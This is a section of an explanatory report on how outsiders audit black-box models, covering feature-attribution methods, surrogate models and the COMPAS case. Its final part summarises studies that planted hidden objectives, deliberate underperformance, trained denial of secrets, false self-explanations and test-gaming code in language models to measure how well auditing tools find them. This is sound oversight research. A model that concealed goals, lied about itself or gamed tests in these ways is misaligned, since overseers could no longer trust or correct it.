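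Researchers have measured how much these methods miss by testing them on collections with known differences. Movva and colleagues labeled encyclopedia articles positive if they belonged to any of five categories, then tested whether HypotheSAEs could identify the categories from those labels. It recovered two exactly. The other three were slightly too broad or too narrow, such as New York highways instead of roads across the Northeast. On a scale where 1 means the same category and 0.5 a related one, the average match was 0.70 with five categories and 0.61 with 15. On a similar scale, Jiang and colleagues' method averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for changes of tone.

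They also hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the combinations by looking for components that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. A language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

An obvious difference can hide a subtler one. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built 300 pairs of text collections, each pair differing in two ways. For example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sports, and the other in French and mostly about art. The system had to report the difference in topic, although the difference in language was more obvious. It was right 12% more often when the researchers told it what kind of difference they wanted. But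 an outsider who gives such a hint has already chosen where to look, so the method is less like discovery and more like testing.

These recovery rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve with an unfamiliar model. The known differences were mostly topics, genres, tones and languages, which any capable language model can recognise. The researchers also planted these differences in collections of text, instead of training a model to have a hidden trait, as some audits do.

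### What the second model misses

Dunlap and colleagues compared their system, VibeCheck, with people. In an earlier study, 200 people had compared answers from humans and ChatGPT and found ten differences. VibeCheck found eight of them. It missed that ChatGPT may invent facts, and that ChatGPT keeps strictly to the question while people also consider what the question implies. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, the second model, missed these differences because they are weaknesses of GPT models. An outsider who uses a similar model to read the outputs may therefore miss faults that the two models share.

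The list of components can also have gaps. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 components in the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used had labels. They suggest that Goodfire, the company that published the autoencoder, may have removed many of the harmful features. Those may be the most important ones for someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour.

Even when the second model encodes a property, its embeddings may not group texts by it. Jiang and colleagues clustered the same 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using two representations. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as time, money or counting objects. When the researchers kept only the autoencoder components related to reasoning, the solutions grouped by style. For example, one group used "first" and "then", and another used "so" and "since".

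Averages can also hide properties. If a black box gives longer answers to mathematics questions than another model does, but shorter answers to cooking questions, the two may have the same average length. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to look for differences under particular conditions, but the researcher has to specify the conditions.

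### Same meaning, different mechanism

Even if the second model groups the black box's answers sensibly and the labels pass every check, the answers in one group could come from different processes inside the black box. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) investigated this in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* using Qwen3-8B, an open model whose activations they could read.

The study sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. It represented each answer by an embedding of its meaning and by its attributions, which estimate how much each internal component raised or lowered the logits of the answer's tokens. The method clusters the answers using both representations at once, and splits a cluster when the gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for adding another.

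When asked who sang a particular song, the model named many different artists. The three broadest clusters separated its answers by style instead of by artist. One contained formatted answers that named a solo singer, another contained answers that named and described bands, and the third contained answers with little formatting.

Cho and colleagues report that clustering by both views gave a lower combined error than clustering by either alone in 94% of settings. That figure is hard to interpret. In one setting, clustering by both views put nearly all the answers to each question in a single cluster and had an attribution error of 18.9, while clustering by attributions alone produced more clusters and had an error of 45.1. Splitting answers into more clusters cannot increase the error if each cluster has the best possible centre, so the two errors are probably not comparable.

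Their intervention experiment is better evidence. For each cluster, they chose a typical answer and strengthened or weakened the five or ten internal components with the largest attributions. If the answers in a cluster share a mechanism, this should raise or lower the probability of all of them. For clusters based on both meaning and attributions, the rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was between 0.20 and 0.35, depending on the settings. For clusters based on meaning alone, it was roughly zero (between −0.13 and 0.05).

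Cho and colleagues used attributions to form the combined clusters, which gave those clusters an advantage, but even their correlations were modest. The result for meaning alone suggests a problem for outsiders, who cannot compute attributions. A cluster of similar answers may be a real regularity in what the model writes without corresponding to any one feature inside it.

### Between discovery and testing

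*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes this kind of approach as generating hypotheses and then testing them. The first step is discovery, and Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best at finding unknown concepts, even if other methods work better once someone knows which concept to look for.

With a ready-made autoencoder, though, the search means testing a very long list of features that Jiang and colleagues had before they looked at any of Grok-4's answers. Training an autoencoder on the outputs under study makes the list less fixed, but its features can still only combine information that the second model's embeddings contain.

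The second half, testing, removes many false leads. Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of their three real collections, and 45 of the 60 still predicted the target on texts they had held back. The best of three competing methods produced 24 that did. But a property that passes the test may only accompany the real cause. For example, a black box that gives low scores to reviews mentioning food poisoning may be responding to their angry tone.

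Jiang and colleagues then separated such explanations for Tulu-3, an open model with public training data. In 10,000 training examples, their method found that mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with "hope" in the response. The word came from the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers narrowed the possible triggers to five properties of the prompt, then wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and it sometimes did so even for coding problems.

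An outsider could look for similar links in a closed model's answers without its training data. Jiang and colleagues did this for successive OpenAI models and found that role-play requests were increasingly associated with answers that described objects as if they were people. On 185 new role-play prompts, newer models gave such descriptions more often, and GPT-5 almost always did. This confirmed the trend across models, but testing whether role-play triggered the descriptions would require matching prompts without role-play.

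## What does testing a chosen set of features establish?

A tester still has to check the hypotheses that a second model writes about a black box, and can just as well start from their own list of features. The list might contain the columns of a loan application, the sentences of a prompt, or a concept such as rudeness. These are all properties of the input, so testing them does not show which units or directions the black-box model uses.

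### From shuffled columns to Shapley values

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become when a tester shuffles the values of one feature. Leo Breiman used it in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Suppose a model predicts how much of a loan each applicant will repay. A tester shuffles the incomes among the applicants, leaves the other columns alone, and runs the model again. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) defines the model's reliance on income as its average error after the shuffle divided by its average error before. A reliance of 1 means the error stays the same, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles.

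Shuffling can produce applicants who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old with a pension. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which swaps values only between rows that match on all the other features. Their example is a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth. Swapping wealth only between people of the same age measures how much the model relies on information that wealth provides and age does not. With many features, though, few rows match exactly on all the others.

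Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, produces a curve of the model's average output at different values of a feature. To plot the curve for income, the tester sets every applicant's income to 20,000 and averages the model's outputs, then does the same for 30,000, 40,000 and so on. Unlike permutation importance as Fisher and colleagues define it, partial dependence doesn't require the correct answers.

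LIME, from 2016, explains a single output. It makes many variations of one input, for example by deleting words from a review, and queries the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, counting variations close to the original input more heavily, and reports one weight per word. The linear model is a surrogate that imitates the black box only near that input. Unlike the surrogates that researchers train to recover units, it has no units to compare with the black box's.

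Shapley values divide one output among the features. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its players, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into a widely used method called SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the tester keeps the features in the set S at their actual values and fills in the others from a baseline, such as the training data. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

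φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S without feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. This is the average change in v from adding feature i, over all the orders in which one could add the features. With only two features,

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way of dividing the output that meets certain conditions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists three: the values add up to the difference between this output and the baseline, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contributions grow never gets a smaller value.

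Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so 20 features have 1,048,576. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, uses only a sample of them. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that it fits an additive model to v by regression and samples mostly very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in every row of the data, with an average of 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Here v(∅) is 0, and v({1}) and v({1, 2}) are both 1. But v({2}) depends on how the tester fills in the missing x₁:

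- If the tester draws x₁ independently of x₂, its average is 0, so v({2}) is 0. The Shapley values are (1, 0).
- If the tester draws x₁ only from rows where x₂ is 1, it is always 1, so v({2}) is 1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

The values (1, 0) correctly show that the model ignores x₂, but calculating them requires the model's outputs for pairs such as (−1, 1), which never occur in the data. The values (0.5, 0.5) avoid unrealistic inputs but give half the credit to x₂. Two testers can therefore report different Shapley values for the same output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP ignores dependence between features by default, so it would give (1, 0) here.

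Someone who has only the recorded rows cannot calculate the model's output at (1, 0), because the functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all fit every row. A single query at (1, 0) would distinguish them, since they return 1, 0 and ½ respectively.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features, meaning features that are linearly related, can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. For example, if one training run produces the model x₁ and another produces x₂, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features tied. The paper proposes averaging over many models, which helps identify which features are useful for a task, but not which feature a particular black box uses.

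### Two features that matter only together

Now suppose the inputs are two random bits, and the model computes x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The output is 1 half the time whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂. Both partial dependence curves are therefore flat at ½, and a tester who relied on them would conclude that neither bit matters, even though the two bits together determine the output.

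The film-review classifier with four phrases has the same structure, so the average effect of adding "not" is zero.

Permutation importance shows that each bit matters. If the model starts with no errors, shuffling x₁ makes about half its answers wrong. Shapley values also give each bit credit. At the input (1, 0), v({1, 2}) is 1 and every other v is ½, so each bit gets ¼.

But these Shapley values do not show that the bits interact. The additive function g = ½x₁ + ½(1 − x₂) also returns 1 at (1, 0) and has the same Shapley values there, ¼ and ¼. If both bits change, the XOR model still returns 1, but g returns 0. A local linear surrogate can also miss this interaction. Fitted to (1, 0) and its two closest neighbours, (0, 0) and (1, 1), it would be x₁ − x₂. That predicts −1 at (0, 1), where the XOR model returns 1.

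A tester can look for interactions by changing several features at once, but 20 features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

### Applying the tests to language models

Unlike a table, a prompt has no columns, so a tester has to decide what counts as a feature. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses the tokens of a question and its accompanying image as features to measure how much a model relies on the question's wording instead of the image. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates Shapley values for pieces of information in a prompt, such as energy prices.

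"Without this feature" has no obvious meaning for text. To measure the effect of high energy prices, a tester could compare a prompt that mentions them with one that mentions long-run average prices, or with one that leaves energy out. If the model does not treat unmentioned prices as average ones, the two comparisons will give different results.

Randomness causes another problem, because the usual guarantees assume that the same input always produces the same output. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, whether or not the prompt contains some irrelevant sentence. If we sample one answer with the sentence and one without it, they will differ 42% of the time, so the sentence may get credit even though it has no effect. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that which guarantees still hold depends on how the calculation is implemented, and that there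 are trade-offs between these guarantees, speed and agreement with the exact Shapley values.

Even a ten-sentence prompt has 1,024 possible subsets of sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) avoids querying the black box with every subset by training a surrogate on embeddings of the sentences in prompts and responses. The surrogate then estimates which prompt sentences influenced a response, with no further queries to the black box. Because these estimates come from the surrogate, they are right about the black box only if the surrogate correctly predicts how the black box would respond if each sentence were removed.

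### Can attributions predict the effect of a change?

A tester often wants to know what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether attributions (the values that methods like SHAP give to each feature) can answer such questions. Their theorems cover every method that has two properties:

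- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature.

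A model with one feature shows the difficulty. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). For f(x) = 3x − 2x², the attribution is 1, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.88. For f(x) = x(1 − x), the attribution is 0, but the output still changes when x moves away from 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within some interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

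Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a tester may do no better than random guessing when using an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. They give the tester's decision rule two scores, its lowest chance of being right among all models whose output rises and its lowest chance among all those whose output falls. A coin flip scores 50% on each, while always answering "rises" scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution, the two scores add up to at most 100%, so it cannot beat these two rules, which ignore the model.

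A rule could work for nearly every model and still fail this standard. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that errors can be common. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they give conditions under which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions predict the effects of changing one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results are weak evidence about visible objects, because each feature was a single pixel.

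Their positive finding is that a tester can answer a well-defined question by querying the model directly. To check whether the output is sensitive to a feature, the tester changes the feature to random values within a chosen range and sees whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. If the model ignores the feature, this never gives a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, n queries detect a sensitive model with probability

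1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the size of the range and ε is the smallest change in output that matters. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially when the tester varies several features together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 queries.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to answer a different question, which is how to divide the gap between one output and the average. Given a baseline, that question has a definite answer, and the uniqueness result supports using Shapley values to answer it.

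*Shapley in Context* (2026) makes a stronger defence, arguing that baseline Shapley values, which replace absent features with fixed values, are reliable for language models that read financial text because they respect principles that financial experts expect to hold. Many of these principles concern monotonicity, which means that an output should move in only one direction as a feature increases. For example, if a model's risk estimate never falls as debt rises, debt above the baseline cannot get a negative Shapley value. But a positive value does not show that the model is monotonic. With a baseline of 0, the function 3x − 2x² gives x = 1 a positive value, even though the function decreases once x exceeds 0.75.

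The two positions are compatible. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that attributions can be informative if one assumes more about the model, and that attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem also requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly cover a sentence that is either present or absent. A tester can delete such a sentence and query the model again.

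### What does a good fit prove?

A tester could also train a surrogate on all the features at once and measure how well it predicts the black box. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, did this with two human judges, who each estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. Hoffman predicted their estimates with a weighted sum of the nine. The predictions had a correlation of 0.948 with one judge's estimates and 0.829 with the other's. Correcting for the judges' inconsistency when they repeated the task raised these correlations to about 1 and 0.907.

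Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction of a judge's judgements would not establish the mental process behind them. If X + Y predicts the judgements and is never negative, then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are equal. Hoffman called such a model "paramorphic" because it can match the judgements without matching how the judge reached them. The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite, for example, are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures.

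Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. The points agreed closely with the formula's weights for the judge whom the formula predicted less well, but less closely for the judge whom it predicted almost perfectly. That second judge may have described the process wrongly, or may have reached the formula's answers in another way.

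A well-fitting formula can even give weight to information that the judge never had. In one of Hoffman's examples, the judgements correlate 0.4 with one piece of information and 0 with another, and the two pieces correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting formula gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second piece would get the same weight if the judge had never seen it, because it lets the formula filter out irrelevant variation in the first. Hoffman proposed a different measure of importance, which gives the second piece a weight of zero here. But no measure based on fit can distinguish between two features that always have the same value.

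### Does COMPAS depend on race?

COMPAS is a commercial system that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and analysed them in 2016. The data gave it a fixed set of inputs and outputs, with many of the inputs missing.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a regression on 6,172 defendants. After adjusting for age group, gender, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. For the score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%. ProPublica also reported that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores, so any dependence on race would have to come through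 the answers to those questions. COMPAS's owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), rejected the finding of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* alleges several statistical errors, including misspecified regression models.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, identified a problem with the regression, in which ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age groups. If the score falls steadily with age, a 19-year-old will score higher than a 24-year-old in the same group. If Black defendants are also younger on average within a group, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

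To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. They reasoned that these scores belonged mostly to people with no criminal history whose first arrest was recent, so little besides age would affect them. The lower edge of the plot was curved, although the formula in the company's guide gives age a constant weight, which would produce a straight line. For the general score, the edge fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

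They then subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict what remained, with and without race. Including race made little difference. For the general score, for example, it reduced a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The evidence about age is fairly strong. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker quote the company's reply that the formula in its guide was informal and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This suggests that COMPAS transforms age, although the company did not give the actual formula.

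The conclusion about race is less secure. Adding race reduced the error by 1.7% to 3.2% in all eight comparisons that Rudin and colleagues report, so it contained a little extra information. They also had no data on the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse, which they suspected were highly correlated with race. They point out that an accurate surrogate that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race. Criminal history and age can partly stand in for race, so an almost equally accurate surrogate without race does not prove that COMPAS is independent of it either.

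Fisher and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by calculating the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex across a broad class of surrogates that predict COMPAS scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and features that might stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these surrogates relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

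### Signs of a missing feature

A surrogate can identify the features a black box uses when the tester has all the black box's inputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, checked this on two scores with known inputs. One was a formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the police is carrying a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. A surrogate given 40 features recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave zero to everything else. The other was a Chicago police score. The surrogate relied on the eight features that the police said they used. It did not rely on eight others, including race and sex, even though these others contained information about actual shootings.

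A surrogate that lacks some of the inputs will usually leave part of the output unexplained. COMPAS is a computer program, so the same answers should always produce the same score. Anything a surrogate can't explain must come from a missing input, a surrogate of the wrong form, or errors in the data. Rudin and colleagues could not tell which of these caused their surrogate's errors. Hoffman could rule out missing information, because the judges saw only the nine pieces of information that Hoffman gave them. For the second judge, the weighted sum left 17.7% of the variance unexplained even after the correction for inconsistency, which suggests this judge did not simply add up the information.

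Tan and colleagues devised a more specific test for missing inputs. They trained one model to predict the black box's score and another to predict the real outcome, using the same features. Suppose the black box also uses employment, which is not in the data but helps to predict reoffending. Both models will then tend to err on the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated. Tan and colleagues found that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one key feature that COMPAS uses.

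The test cannot identify which feature is missing. It also cannot detect a missing feature that doesn't help predict the outcome, because leaving it out would affect only the errors in predicting the score. Correlated errors could also have another cause, such as a combination of features that matters for both the score and the outcome but that neither model can represent.

Missing features can also distort the apparent importance of the others. Tan and colleagues used a surrogate for COMPAS to estimate the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues objected that if age is correlated with the missing survey answers, the surrogate would use age as a proxy for them, and the estimate would be wrong.

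Even a perfect fit does not show that the list of features is complete. If a black box uses only x₂, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, a surrogate that uses only x₁ will predict every output, so the fit will give no sign that x₂ is missing.

### Changing one concept in a text

A tester who can choose the queries can separate features that always occur together in existing data. With text, the tester can do this by writing versions of a passage that differ in only one respect. In CEBaB, a 2022 collection of restaurant reviews, people rewrote each review to change what it conveyed about one aspect, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest the same. Suppose a model gives "The food was great but the waiter was rude" a 0.55 probability of being positive, and this rises to 0.90 when "rude" becomes "kind". The change in service then has an effect of 0.35 on the model's output for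 this review.

*LIBERTy* (2026) distinguishes this individual effect from the average effect over many texts, which can hide individual effects that cancel, like those of "not". It also changes texts differently, using an explicit model of which concepts influence which others to carry each change through to its consequences. For example, changing a 40-year-old employee's age to 80 might also make the person retired. The result measures the total effect of age, whereas keeping the person's job the same would measure the effect of age alone.

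Language models can now write the edits, but each edit must be checked for unintended changes. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) gives an example in which a language model changes how soft a papaya is by writing "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya." The method checks that the softness has changed as intended and counts unintended changes to other concepts on a list. In this example the rule allows one unintended change, and colour is the only other concept on the list, so the edit would have passed even if the colour had changed too. This kind of check also cannot detect changes to concepts that are not on the list, such as the length or tone of the sentence.

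When an edit changes only one property, a tester can show that a model's output depends on that property without assuming anything about the model's architecture, training or internal features. For example, if a model without randomness gives different outputs for two texts that differ only in the politeness of the waiter, its output depends on that politeness. Similarly, raising x₁ from 3 to 4 raises the output of networks A, B and C by 1, even though their hidden layers differ. If the model's answers are random, the tester has to sample enough of them to show that the two texts lead to different probabilities.

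It is much harder to show that an output does not depend on a property than to show that it does. One pair of texts with different outputs establishes dependence, but even after a thousand pairs with equal outputs, the next pair could differ. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' test, for example, assumes a limit L on how fast the output can change.

Two texts rarely differ in only one property. Replacing "rude" with "kind" makes the waiter more polite, but it also changes a word, and the model might respond to the word "kind" wherever it appears. The tester can reduce this doubt by showing the waiter's politeness in many different ways, such as a smile, an apology or free bread. If the output rises each time, the model is probably not responding to just one particular word.

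Someone able to run COMPAS could test it similarly, by submitting the same questionnaire twice with one answer changed to see whether the score depends on that answer. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items are not used to calculate the risk score, and changing them one at a time would be a way to check this. Finding out whether the answers that do affect the score stand in for race would still require data on how different groups answer them.

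## How much does access to the internals add?

Testers who suspect that a model's output depends on a particular concept can confirm it by changing that concept in a text, but they will find a dependence they don't suspect only if it shows up in queries chosen for other reasons. If a model behaves strangely on one input in a million, 100,000 random queries have about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour, since (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about three million queries. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million queries a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

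A tester who guesses the right topic needs far fewer queries. If the behaviour occurs on one in a hundred inputs about that topic, 300 queries about it give the same 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In theory, though, a model can have behaviours that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

Access to the weights and activations might make this search unnecessary, because the weights behind a rare behaviour are there even when the behaviour doesn't occur. Researchers have tested this by planting a trait in a model, so that they know the right answer, and having investigators look for it with different tools. They call such models "model organisms".

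### Audits with a known answer

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much any one technique or kind of access contributes. In another 2025 study, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

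People cannot audit the same model again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. They planted 14 traits in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. In each model, the trait came from either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. The agent could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

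With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best additional tools all used only the model's inputs and outputs:

- Having the model continue raw text, outside the format of a conversation, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Choosing the first words of its answer and letting it continue, which is called prefilling, raised success to 51.6%.

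In each case, a second language model wrote many different prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same three methods did no better than chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or change the model's activations, and none did as well as these three. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, and they reduced success by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. One tool, which adds a vector to the activations to make a model more honest, reduced success from 35.5% to 22.3% overall. With this tool, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

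Access to the internals helped much more in some cases than on average. In one model with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the trait in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight attempts. The autoencoder showed active components for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and confirm the trait through ordinary queries. But prefilling with generated prompts succeeded in 15 attempts.

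None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find the trait of praising Anthropic researchers. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the trait in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Evidence from the internals can also be too vague to act on. One trait was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. One of the autoencoder's active components was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the trait.

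### Secrets of a known kind

In these audits the agent had to find a trait without knowing what sort of trait it was. The task in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) is closer to confirming a suspicion. The researchers trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave answers that assumed the user's gender. The researchers told the auditor, a smaller language model, what kind of secret to expect, and it had to guess the secret itself. For the user's gender, it only had to choose between two answers.

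When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and having the model write the user's message revealed the encoded instruction and the gender over 90% of the time. Information from the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment. For the secret word, nearly every method failed on direct questions, although prefilling did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

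Activations were more useful on ordinary prompts, where the model was using its secret instead of refusing to discuss it. On these prompts, adding tokens derived from the activations raised the auditor's success in most settings. Tokens derived the same way from the original model, before it was trained to keep a secret, generally did not help.

Both studies classify prefilling and having the model write the user's turn as black-box methods because they involve only text. Many chat services do not offer them, and Cywiński and colleagues describe continuing a partly written user message as non-standard access. Someone using an ordinary chat window should therefore not expect to match the highest success rates in either study.

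### When a model's explanations mislead

Tools that read activations can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car from ten pieces of information, only one to four of which mattered. Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

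For each model, an agent saw ten decisions and predicted the model's other decisions. Sometimes the agent also saw the model's own explanation or information from its internals. Of the methods that used internals, relevance patching helped most. It is related to gradients and estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. For comparison, a simple program searched for decision trees that fitted the same ten decisions.

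| Information used | Correct explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions, searched for decision trees | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked slightly better than examining its internals. When it did not, relevance patching added about four or five percentage points to the agent's accuracy. For models that gave false explanations, the tree search (last row) did almost as well without any internal information, because it assumed the right kind of rule, which a real auditor would rarely know.

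Relevance patching gave a larger advantage in identifying which pieces of information the model used. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named items, it reached 78.4% for models that gave no explanation, compared with 61.6% using the ten decisions alone. It also helped more when the agent had fewer decisions to work from. With only three, it was about ten points better at predicting the others for models that gave no explanation or a false one.

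Several better-known methods did not reliably help, including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies a model's last layer to earlier activations to see which words score highest. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored, such as a car's colour, and hardly at all on whether the model used that information to decide. Gradients did reflect whether the model used it, but an outsider who can only type text cannot obtain them.

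### From planted traits to natural behaviour

How easily a tool finds a planted trait depends on how the researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait displayed it about equally often. They then tested the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the outputs of those models.

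The tools also tended to work better when auditors could compare a model with the version from before the trait was planted. Many commercial models have no obvious version to compare with, so the tools may work less well on them than in planted-trait audits.

Planting a trait can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that training them to make decisions had made them worse at general conversation. Retraining the models by a different method repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most at recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most, so some of its poor performance in the original study may be due to damaged models.

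In an audit of a real model, no trait has been planted, so nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one such audit, which looked for traits including sycophancy and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release. Researchers can still check an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do when the input changes.

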